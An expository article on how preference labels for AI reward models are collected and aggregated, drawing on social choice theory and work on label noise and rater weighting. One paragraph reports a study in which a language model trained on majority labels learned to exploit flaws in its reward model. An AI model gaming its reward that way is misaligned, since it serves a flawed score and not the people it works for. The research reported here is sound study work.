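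The effect depended heavily on which labels Wu flipped. Flipping the 30% of comparisons with the smallest gaps changed the small model's preference on 40% of comparisons, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps changed it on 23%. This is worrying because real errors are more common on close calls. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that errors in public preference datasets range from a minor share of labels to nearly half, and notes that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. But Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, which consistently trains the reward model toward the wrong answer. Raters who guess on close calls would be right about half the time, so their labels should do much less damage.

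Label errors also reduce accuracy more on some subjects than on others. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), average accuracy on RewardBench fell gradually from 84.3% with clean labels to 53.2% when all the labels were random. Accuracy on safety questions stayed above 74% at every noise level except completely random labels, while accuracy on reasoning and difficult chat questions fell more.

### Fewer, better labels

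Several experiments have found that a smaller, cleaner dataset works better than a larger one, although in theory more labels are better when all are equally reliable. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a language model with 125 million parameters labeled the HH comparisons, and a model about ten times larger trained on those labels. A separate reward model provided the standard for judging the results. The larger model scored 70.0% when trained on the 30% of labels that the small model was most confident about, 66.7% when trained on all of them, and 65.7% when trained on the original human labels.

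Discarding most of the labels can help when their quality varies. Suppose 3,000 labels are 90% accurate and another 6,000 are 55% accurate. The good labels alone score 1,920 on the information measure. All 9,000 together, counted equally, have an average accuracy of 66.7% and score only 1,000, because the weak labels add more noise than signal. If the developer keeps them all and weights each by 2p − 1, where p is its accuracy, they score 1,980. Equal weights can therefore reduce accuracy even when no two raters vote on the same comparison.

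At larger scales, too, performance doesn't depend only on size. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on about 290,000 pairs, only 1.8% of a curated collection of 16 million, and it beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Developers can also get more accurate labels without paying for extra votes, by choosing responses that are easier to tell apart. Sun and colleagues assume that raters find it easier to judge responses that differ more in quality. In their worked example, doubling the spread of quality among the responses raises label accuracy from 67.5% to 77.8%, about as much as going from one vote to three when each rater is right 70% of the time. One way to increase the spread is to compare responses to different prompts, which improved their reward models most when responses to the same prompt were very similar. However, an existing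 reward model simulated the raters in these experiments, and people may find comparisons across prompts, such as a tax answer against a poem, strange to make.

Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler loss, which trains a classifier to predict, from a response alone, whether it won or lost its comparison. This loss did better than Bradley–Terry in most of their roughly 12,000 training runs, which covered error rates from 5% to 38% and datasets of 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

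### Whether to keep split votes

An early experiment suggested that training on a mixture of comparisons with high and low agreement produces a more accurate reward model than training only on those with high agreement. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, drew four sets of 2,000 comparisons from the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, and trained a reward model on each. The mixed set gave the most accurate reward model, and the set with the lowest agreement gave the least accurate.

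The reward model trained on the high-agreement set had the highest rank correlation with experts' ratings of whether a summary matched its source (0.75), while the model trained on the mixed set had the highest correlations for coherence (0.54) and relevance (0.74). Unanimous comparisons probably contain more obvious mistakes, so a reward model trained only on them has few examples of subtler differences to learn from.

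More recent studies compare training on all the votes for a comparison with training on a single label for the majority's choice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested their reward models on held-out votes. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, tested theirs on RewardBench and PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences.

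| Training data | Tested on | All votes | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Held-out votes | 64.8% | 66.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Held-out votes | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% |

Neither training on majority labels nor training on all votes is consistently better, and most of the differences are small. Majority labels make reward models more confident, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. On MultiPref comparisons where nobody opposed the majority's choice, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response a 79% chance of winning, compared with 67% for the model trained on all votes. But it was also more confident on comparisons that most raters had called a tie, giving its preferred response a 66% chance compared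 with 58%.

This overconfidence may cause problems during reinforcement learning. Fang and colleagues used reward models trained on MultiPref for reinforcement learning and judged the results with a stronger reward model. With majority labels, the language model's responses soon began to get worse because the model had learned to exploit flaws in its reward model. This didn't happen with the standard reward model trained on all the votes. For a developer who already has several votes per comparison, that seems a better reason to keep them than the mixed accuracy results.

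### When the majority's favorite loses

Researchers in these experiments usually assume that one response is better and treat split votes mainly as uncertainty. When raters disagree because their values differ, a reward model still has to put all the responses in a single order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley–Terry training orders responses by Borda count, the average share of votes each response wins against the alternatives.

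*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five people choosing a color. Two rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue is the majority's favorite and beats both red and green three votes to two. This is what happens when all five vote on every pair and a developer fits Bradley–Terry scores to the 15 votes, setting green's score to 0.

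| Color | Votes against red | Votes against blue | Votes against green | Total | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1.55 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 | 1.24 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 | 0.00 |

Red gets the highest score. The fitted model gives red a 58% chance of beating blue, although only 40% of the voters prefer it.

Every vote counts equally in the loss, but the scores are fitted to all the comparisons together, not to the majority in each pair. When the loss is at its minimum, the total number of votes the scores predict for each color equals the number it received. Raising a color's score raises its predicted total, so the color with the most votes gets the highest score, no matter which colors it was compared with when it won them. Red's 5–0 win over green therefore makes up for its loss to blue, and the model scores red above blue even though most votes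 between the two went to blue.

The result also depends on which responses the developer samples. In the color example, red comes first only if green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. Below that share, blue comes first, even though people's preferences are the same. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem with near-duplicates. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and adding more of them to the data can change other responses' scores.

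Taking a majority vote on each pair before training instead ranks responses by how many of these pairwise contests they win, which social choice theorists call the Copeland rule. Blue wins two contests, red one and green none, so blue comes first. When raters have different values, the choice between single votes and majority labels can therefore change the ranking as well as the cost. Single votes from random raters lead to the Borda order, while majority labels from large enough panels lead to the Copeland order.

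Red may not be the wrong answer, since two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count tends to favor responses that many people find acceptable over ones that a narrow majority loves and others dislike. A company might well want this for a chatbot that everyone uses, though critics say it rewards blandness.

Borda count can also reject a good compromise. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) considers a model that can't distinguish between three kinds of request and must use one strategy for all of them. In a case that fits the paper's example, strategy A is worth 1, 1 and 0 on the three requests, B is worth 0, 0 and 1, and C is worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. C is the most useful overall, with a total of 2.3 against 2 for A, but A beats C on two of the three requests and has the highest Borda count. Majority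 rule would also choose A, because a vote doesn't record how much better one response is than another. Zhao and colleagues prove that no training method can fully solve this problem using only comparisons, even unlimited, error-free ones.

The Borda theorem assumes unlimited data and a separate score for each response. Real reward models calculate scores from shared features, which lets single votes cancel each other's errors. But Halpern and colleagues give a proof that a reward model with a fixed set of features can prefer one response even when every rater prefers the other. This can happen when votes on many other comparisons determine a feature's weight, and that weight produces the wrong result on the unanimous comparison.

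### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing Borda count with a rule called maximal lotteries. A lottery gives each response a probability of being chosen. One lottery beats another if, when a response is drawn from each, more voters on average prefer the first lottery's response than prefer the second's. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats.

When one response beats every rival by majority vote, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the color example, it therefore gives blue a probability of 100%, whether or not green is an option. Picking a random voter's favorite would instead give blue 60% and red 40%.

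Sometimes no response beats all the others. Suppose Ana ranks red, blue, green, Bob ranks green, red, blue, and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Red beats blue, blue beats green, and green beats red, each by two votes to one. The three colors have equal Borda counts, so which one gets the highest score depends on small accidents in the data or training. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model toward that color. The maximal lottery gives each color a probability of one third.

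A reward model can't represent such a cycle, because its scores put all responses in a single order. Developers can instead use Nash learning from human feedback, in which they train a model to predict which of two responses raters would prefer. They then train the language model against its own outputs to produce responses that win as often as possible against the strongest competing responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that this method approximates a maximal lottery, and in small controlled experiments it followed the majority where standard training did not.

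Maximal lotteries are also better protected against duplicates. Adding exact copies of a response does not change its total probability, although Halpern and colleagues point out that adding near-copies still can. They also report that when votes closely track what raters want, the worst-case shortfall in average satisfaction under maximal lotteries is about as small as any method can achieve with one comparison per rater, and at most about half that of Bradley–Terry training.

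Majority rule has drawbacks too. With two responses, a maximal lottery always picks the one most raters prefer, so if three out of five raters choose the wrong painkiller dose, the model will learn to give that dose every time.

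## Whether a fair procedure is indifferent to accuracy

Drawing raters by lot and counting every vote equally both look fair, and a developer might accept less accurate labels for the sake of fairness. This sacrifice is necessary if fairness requires choosing a procedure without considering how often it reaches the right answer, because any use of raters' skill would then be unfair. Otherwise, the developer can look for the most accurate procedure among the fair ones. Political philosophers have debated this question about elections, and much of their debate applies to labels.

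### Estlund's coin flip

In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (1997), the philosopher David Estlund criticized the view that democratic decisions are legitimate simply because majority rule is a fair procedure. He argued that when people disagree about two options, nothing could be fairer than flipping a coin, yet hardly anyone would accept laws made that way. People who prefer a vote must therefore want something besides fairness, and Estlund thinks they want a better chance of reaching a good decision. He doubts that any theorist holds the pure fairness view, but he uses it to show how little fairness alone can explain.

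Estlund discusses three ways of deciding by chance, and each one has a counterpart in labeling. One is a plain coin flip, which ignores what people think. A developer who used it would record A or B at random without asking any raters, and half the labels would be right.

A Post-Deliberative Coin Flip picks at random among the options that at least one person supports after discussion. An option with one supporter has the same chance as an option with a thousand. Applied to labels, the procedure accepts a unanimous vote and flips a coin whenever raters disagree. The five raters in the example pool are unanimous on only 17.6% of comparisons, so the procedure is right 58.7% of the time. With a large pool, almost every comparison would have some votes on each side, and accuracy would fall to about 50%.

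In the procedure Estlund calls Queen for a Day, a randomly chosen citizen decides. The random single rater scheme works the same way. Popular options are more likely to win, and its labels are right 72% of the time in the five-rater pool.

Fairness alone gives no reason to prefer one of these three to another, or to prefer voting to any of them. Estlund finds Queen for a Day the hardest to reject. It gives every citizen an equal chance of making the decision, while in a large election almost no single vote changes the result. He knows of no strong moral argument against it, so he thinks the case for voting depends on whether voting makes better decisions. If Queen for a Day turned out to make better ones, he would accept it. Condorcet's theorem would settle the question, but Estlund doesn't trust it for politics, because voters may not be independent or better than chance and there are often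 more than two options.

Developers can take this comparison further than Estlund could, because a preference label has only two options and developers can use gold questions to check whether raters do better than chance. It is still doubtful that raters' judgments are independent, because raters often fall for the same persuasive response.

### What equal treatment allows

Social choice theorists usually express equal treatment as two conditions. Anonymity means that if two raters swap votes, the result stays the same. Neutrality means that if every rater switches to the other response, the result switches too. When a scheme uses chance, the result is the probability that each response becomes the label.

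Anonymity makes the label depend only on how many votes each response gets, and neutrality makes the scheme treat a 4–1 vote for A just like a 4–1 vote for B. With five votes, the developer can then choose only how likely the response with more votes is to win at 5–0, at 4–1 and at 3–2.

| Scheme | Larger side wins at 5–0 | At 4–1 | At 3–2 | Accuracy in the five-rater pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
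| The response with fewer votes wins | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.3% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50.0% |
| Coin flip unless unanimous | 100% | 50% | 50% | 58.7% |
| Random single rater | 100% | 80% | 60% | 72.0% |
| Equal-weight majority | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.7% |

All five schemes treat raters equally and favor neither response, but their accuracy ranges from 12.3% to 87.7%. In this pool, the larger side is right 99.6% of the time when raters split 5–0, 96.4% at 4–1 and 74.4% at 3–2. Raising the probability of following the larger side at any of these splits therefore makes the labels more accurate, so equal-weight majority is the most accurate scheme that treats raters equally and favors neither response.

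Anonymity and neutrality allow a procedure that is indifferent to accuracy, but they don't require one. A developer can replace a coin flip with a majority vote without treating anyone less equally, though Estlund is right that these conditions alone give no reason to do so.

In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, Kenneth May (1952) studied votes between two options, with abstentions and ties allowed. He proved that simple majority is the only rule that always gives a definite result (which may be a tie), is anonymous and neutral, and is also positively responsive. Positive responsiveness means that if A is winning or tied and one voter moves toward A while nobody else changes, A must win outright.

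The proof is short for five raters who all vote. Suppose a rule chooses label B when A leads 3–2. By neutrality, it must choose A when B leads 3–2. Now let one of B's three supporters switch to A. A was already winning and has gained a vote, so by positive responsiveness it must still win. But A now leads 3–2, and we supposed that the rule chooses B in that case. Calling a 3–2 vote a tie leads to the same contradiction. A must therefore win at 3–2, and by positive responsiveness it also wins with more votes.

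Positive responsiveness rules out giving the label to the response with fewer votes, but it doesn't by itself explain what is wrong with using a random single rater. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, points out that May considers only rules that never use chance and doesn't explicitly justify excluding others. Drawing one vote at random satisfies a looser version of each of May's conditions. It always produces a decision, it favors no voter or option, and each extra vote for A makes A more likely to win. A plain coin flip fails even the looser version of responsiveness because votes have no effect on it.

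None of May's conditions refers to accuracy. A developer who wants majority rule for its accuracy still needs Condorcet's assumptions about competence and independence. When most raters are wrong, majority rule still satisfies May's conditions but makes the labels less accurate.

### When nothing distinguishes the raters

Anonymity does not reduce accuracy if the developer cannot tell raters apart. Suppose each rater's competence is drawn independently from the same distribution, with an average above one half, and the developer has no test scores. From the developer's point of view, every rater then has the same average probability of being right. The log-odds rule gives them all the same weight, which makes it a majority vote. If errors are independent, no other rule is more accurate.

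The painkiller vote shows how much a test can change. Two raters chose A and three chose B. Suppose the developer knows the pool has two raters with accuracy 0.9 and three with accuracy 0.6, but not which are which. A 3–2 vote then favors the larger side by about 2.9 to 1, so B is the sensible label, though it is wrong here. If the developer then learns that the two more accurate raters chose A, the same five votes favor A by 24 to 1.

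Equal votes made the best use of what the developer knew before the test, but keeping them afterwards means ignoring the scores. In this pool, a developer who has the scores and still insists on anonymity loses 5 percentage points of accuracy, though there may be good reasons to accept that loss.

### Lottery voting

Ben Saunders, who raised the objection to May's theorem, defends a procedure he calls lottery voting. Everyone votes, and the organizer draws one vote at random to decide the outcome. This produces the same labels as picking a single rater at random, although a developer would save money by drawing the rater first and paying for only one vote.

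Saunders defines democracy as a system whose decisions respond to what members of the group want, and political equality as giving everyone equal influence or an equal chance of it. Neither definition requires the option with more votes to win. He adapts an example of a society where three-quarters of people care only about cost, one-quarter care about beauty, and the two values conflict in four decisions. Under majority rule, the larger group wins all four. A coin flip would give each group two wins on average, which seems too generous to a quarter of the population. Lottery voting gives the smaller group one win on average, in proportion to its size.

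In reply to Estlund, Saunders agrees that if fairness were the only consideration, a coin flip would be as good as a vote. But he thinks this shows only that fairness isn't sufficient to justify democracy, and that it may still be part of the justification. Requiring decisions to respond to people's votes rules out the coin flip but still allows lottery voting, so someone who prefers majority rule has to give a further reason. Saunders also objects to treating lottery voting as a random choice, because the winning option is always one that somebody deliberately chose.

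Other critics of Estlund draw a simpler distinction between a vote and a coin flip. A vote tends to select what most people think best, and one can value that without believing in any independent standard of good decisions. How much this reply matters for preference labels depends on what a label is supposed to match. If it is the majority's opinion, then selecting what most people think best is the same as being accurate, and the disagreement with Estlund disappears. If it is a fact, such as a safe dose, an answer's popularity is valuable only as evidence that the answer is correct.

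Saunders thinks lottery voting makes sense mainly where a lasting minority would otherwise always lose, no option is terrible, and the dispute isn't purely factual. He concedes that majority rule may be better when people are sometimes in the majority and sometimes not, since a lottery often satisfies fewer people. These limits exclude many comparisons, including the painkiller one, which is factual and has a dangerous option. The choice between religious and secular comfort for a grieving user fits his conditions much better, especially if the same raters would lose every such vote.

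But drawing votes by lot during labeling may not give that minority what Saunders wants for it. A model trained purely to maximize reward still gives every grieving user the more popular reply, even if a quarter of the labels favor the reply the minority prefers.

### Estlund's case against rule by experts

Estlund denies that if accuracy matters, the people most likely to be right should decide. He calls rule by those who know best "epistocracy", and thinks it would be illegitimate even if some people do know more about justice than others.

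One of Estlund's reasons is that citizens may reasonably refuse to hand over their moral judgment to anyone, however reliable. He asks the reader to imagine a deck of 1,000 cards, each with a moral statement on it, where exactly 999 of the statements are true. Someone with no firm view draws the statement that physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible. Estlund thinks this person could accept that the statement is almost certainly true and still not adopt it as their own view, because assisted suicide doesn't seem permissible to them. He adds that this attitude may make sense for moral judgments but apparently doesn't for factual ones.

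He also objects to what he calls invidious comparisons. People will disagree about who the moral experts are, and any list of qualifications for moral expertise will be just as controversial as the choice of experts. A government can't fairly demand obedience on the grounds that some people are morally superior if citizens reasonably reject the test used to identify them.

Both objections are strong against giving some raters more say about whether a mourner should hear about faith, but weak against giving a pharmacist more say about a dose. Anyone can look up the answers to the test, and it would be odd to accept that a pharmacist is right 999 times in 1,000 and still have no opinion about the dose. Weighting by skill also doesn't require the outvoted raters to defer, since they can go on believing that the label is wrong.

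Estlund himself allows for accuracy. He thinks a legitimate procedure must be fair and must be the best of those that do better than chance, judged in terms that all reasonable citizens can accept. Skill weights based on checkable facts could plausibly meet that standard, but weights based on the developer's opinions about values could not, at least when the labels are supposed to have the authority of a public decision.

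### Whether earned weights violate equality

Suppose every rater can take the same test, and the developer sets weights only by the scores. As a rule for counting votes, this violates anonymity. If a strong rater and a weak one swap votes in the painkiller example, the strong raters no longer agree, the other three decide, and the label changes from A to B. But if those two raters swap test scores as well as votes, the label stays the same, because the weights depend on raters' scores and not on who the raters are.

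Whether this is equal enough depends partly on the measure of equality. One measure is the probability that changing a rater's vote would change the label.

| Scheme in the five-rater pool | Each strong rater | Each weak rater |
|---|---|---|
| Random single rater | 20% | 20% |
| Equal-weight majority | 30% | 22% |
| Log-odds weights | 38% | 9% |

Only random selection gives everyone exactly the same influence. Under equal votes, a strong rater is decisive more often than a weak one, because the other four votes are more likely to split evenly when one of them comes from a strong rater than when two do. Similarly, Saunders argues that in politics, if five of nine people always vote together, the other four each have a vote but no influence.

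Log-odds weights widen the gap, but the three weak raters together still decide the label whenever the two strong raters disagree, which happens on 18% of comparisons. Saunders thinks unequal votes threaten democracy when they leave some people with effectively no influence, but he doesn't consider them undemocratic in themselves. If the developer lets the best rater decide alone, the other four have no influence.

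Giving some raters more weight is therefore compatible with equality of opportunity, though not with equal influence, as long as everyone has a real chance to earn that weight. A test in difficult English about American drug brands would favor some raters for reasons unrelated to their ability to compare two doses, and an unpaid test would favor those with time to spare.

Users receive the answers, so they have a claim to equal treatment, as raters do. In *An egalitarian challenge to increasing epistemic value in democracy*, Müller and Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) argue that a more accurate procedure can be worse if its remaining errors fall on one group. They imagine a court that hears 100 cases between a rich party and a poor one. Each side deserves to win 50 and loses 10 of those by mistake, so the court is right in 80 cases. The rich then hire lawyers who prevent all the mistakes against them.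 The court is now right in 90 cases, but the poor still win only 40 of the 50 they deserve to win.

Preventing those mistakes doesn't make the poor lose any case they should have won, so it may seem perverse to want the mistakes back. Müller and Ebrahimi Afrouzi therefore add a version in which the lawyers also win one more case unjustly. Accuracy is 89%, still well above the original 80%, but the poor now win only 39 of their 50. Müller and Ebrahimi Afrouzi argue that reasonable people can disagree about this trade, and they don't claim that the original court was better overall. They do hold that between two equally accurate procedures, the one that spreads its errors more evenly is preferable.

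Skill weights can cause the same problem. Suppose 95% of a developer's medical comparisons are about adults and 5% are about children. Three raters have competence 0.9 on adult questions and 0.6 on children's, and the other two have 0.6 on adult questions and 0.9 on children's. If the developer tests all five on the same mix of questions, the three adult specialists get so much weight that their majority decides every label.

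| Scheme | Adult questions | Children's questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 94.3% | 87.7% | 94.0% |
| One weight per rater | 97.2% | 64.8% | 95.6% |
| Separate weights for each kind of question | 97.2% | 92.7% | 97.0% |

Giving each rater a single weight for all questions improves overall accuracy by 1.6 points but makes the labels for questions about children much worse. Parents who use the finished model would have good reason to object, though someone who looked only at overall accuracy would approve the change. In this case the developer can improve both accuracy and equality by scoring raters separately on each kind of question. That requires enough gold questions about children to measure each rater's skill on them, and a test with the same mix of questions as the real work would have to be very long to include enough.

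### Whether raters have a reason to be honest

Random selection has another advantage that doesn't depend on proportional treatment. Voters have nothing to gain by voting for anything except their favorite, because their vote alone may decide the outcome. Allan Gibbard worked out the extent of this advantage in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977).

Gibbard considered schemes in which voters rank the options and the rankings determine each option's probability of winning. A scheme is strategy-proof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their ranking. One example is to draw a ballot at random and choose its top option. Another is to draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. Misreporting can't help there either, because a false vote can only change the winner from the option the voter prefers to the other one.

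He proved that every strategy-proof scheme chooses at random among schemes in which either a single voter has all the influence or only two particular options can win. If there are at least three options, and an option can never win when everyone ranks the same other option above it, the scheme must be a random dictatorship, in which each voter has a fixed probability of being the one whose favorite wins. *A deterministic electoral system satisfying Arrow's four conditions in an easily approached limit* (Sewell, 2025) describes the version with equal chances as the only strategy-proof system that also treats all voters and candidates alike and never elects a candidate whom everyone ranks below another.

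Gibbard called his own examples unattractive and such mixtures "grossly defective" as a way for a community to decide, so he saw the theorem as showing how much a community must give up to guarantee honesty. Sewell likes random dictatorship but reports that most voters strongly dislike it, because they can't check that the draw was random and don't want minorities to have a chance of winning.

For a single comparison on its own, the theorem gives no reason to prefer a random rater, because a majority vote between two responses is already strategy-proof. A rater who wants the label to be A can't do better than to vote for A, whether the developer counts every vote or draws one at random.

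When a reward model combines votes on many comparisons, raters can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying. In the earlier color example, three of the five people rank blue first, red second and green last, but red gets the highest score, with seven votes to blue's six. If one of those three votes for green over red, contrary to their own opinion, red and blue tie at six votes each. If two of them do it, their favorite, blue, wins by six votes to five.

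Choosing a random rater for each comparison doesn't prevent this, because the reward model still adds up the votes. A true random dictatorship would draw one person and follow that person's preferences on everything the model does. It could draw a new person for each user's question, but the result must not depend on combined scores.

Training on everyone's combined votes may be closer to drawing a rater at random than it seems. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, studied a model that chooses between two responses at random, with the probabilities implied by the learned scores. They assumed that each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, and that users ask the same mix of questions that raters judged. Under these assumptions, training on the combined votes gives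 each person the same expected satisfaction as drawing a rater for every question and following that rater's choice. If a rater's honest vote always goes to the response they prefer, voting honestly is also their best strategy.

This is consistent with the color example, where the developer uses only the highest-scoring color, so a small change in the scores can change every answer. In the setting that Wojtowicz and colleagues study, the same false vote would make the model choose green over red slightly more often, which the voter doesn't want, without a large enough benefit elsewhere to make up for it. They also point out that Gibbard's uniqueness result needs a wider range of possible preferences than their assumptions allow. With their narrower range, taking a separate majority vote on each question is strategy-proof too.

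Skill weights can also encourage honesty. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, consider raters who report how likely it is that one response is better than the other. If the developer averages the reports equally, a rater who believes the probability is 70% might report 100% to pull the average up. Hao and Duan assume that the developer later learns from customers which response was really better. After each round, the developer multiplies each rater's weight by

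1 − α × (the average squared difference between the rater's reports and the true answers),

where α sets how quickly weights change. A rater who believes 70% and reports it expects a squared error of 0.21. Reporting 100% raises that to 0.30. Raters who want to keep as much weight as possible should therefore report what they believe.

In this model, equal averaging never identifies the most accurate rater, and its average shortfall compared with that rater persists however many rounds there are. With the changing weights, the shortfall shrinks toward zero. Hao and Duan tested this only with randomly generated preferences and answers, and they assumed that raters care only about their own weight. A rater who wanted to push a political view might give up some weight to do it.

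The scheme also depends on the developer finding out the true answers. If the developer instead scored raters by how often they agreed with the majority, raters would gain weight by predicting each other's votes. A pharmacist who expected most raters to choose a friendlier response that gave the wrong dose would then have a reason to choose it too.

It isn't clear how much this matters for contractors paid per comparison, who may never use the finished model and have little reason to manipulate it. Carelessness seems a more likely problem among them. Strategic voting is a greater risk when raters are volunteers, activists or customers who will be affected by the model.

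### Welfare loss and label error

Wojtowicz and colleagues also proved that random dictatorship can perform extremely badly on welfare, which they measured as the total satisfaction people get from the model, compared with a model that chooses between responses at random. For any fraction, however small, there is some set of preferences for which random dictatorship achieves no more than that fraction of the best possible welfare.

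The worst cases are those in which a few people care a great deal about one outcome and many care slightly about the opposite. Suppose nine people would each get 1 point of satisfaction from a response with a joke in it. A tenth person, who was recently bereaved, would get 20 points from the response without the joke. Each person would get no points from the response they don't prefer.

| How the model chooses | Total satisfaction | Compared with a coin flip |
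|---|---|---|
| Always without the joke | 20.0 | +5.5 |
| Coin flip | 14.5 | 0 |
| A random person's choice | 10.1 | −4.4 |
| Majority's choice | 9.0 | −5.5 |

Drawing a random person does worse than a coin flip here, and majority rule does even worse. Both do badly because they ignore how strongly people feel, so the result is a weak argument for replacing random raters with a majority vote.

We can also infer little from it about label accuracy. A label is wrong when it doesn't match its target, and welfare is low when people get responses that satisfy them less than other responses would. If the target in this example is the response most people prefer, the correct label is the response with the joke. A majority vote of all ten always gives that label and a random single rater gives it 90% of the time, so the majority vote is more accurate even though it produces less satisfaction. Wrong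 labels can also leave welfare unchanged, for example when all of them are on comparisons where users would be equally happy with either response.

Label error has a limit that welfare loss doesn't. For a target with one correct answer, a randomly chosen rater is right exactly as often as the average rater, regardless of what anyone wants or how strongly. That accuracy doesn't determine how much harm the wrong labels do, which could range from a slightly duller story to a dangerous dose.

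The worst cases for welfare may also be rare. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual preferences from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. In all four datasets, random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare. The language model data came from 2,387 Community Alignment raters. Random dictatorship, ordinary training on combined votes, and even the policy that maximized total welfare would each have left some of these raters worse off than random answers. A developer can instead maximize total welfare while keeping everyone at or above a chosen minimum. This lowered average welfare, mostly because protecting a small number of people reduced everyone else's welfare. It also requires an estimate of how strongly each person feels, which a single vote between two responses doesn't provide.
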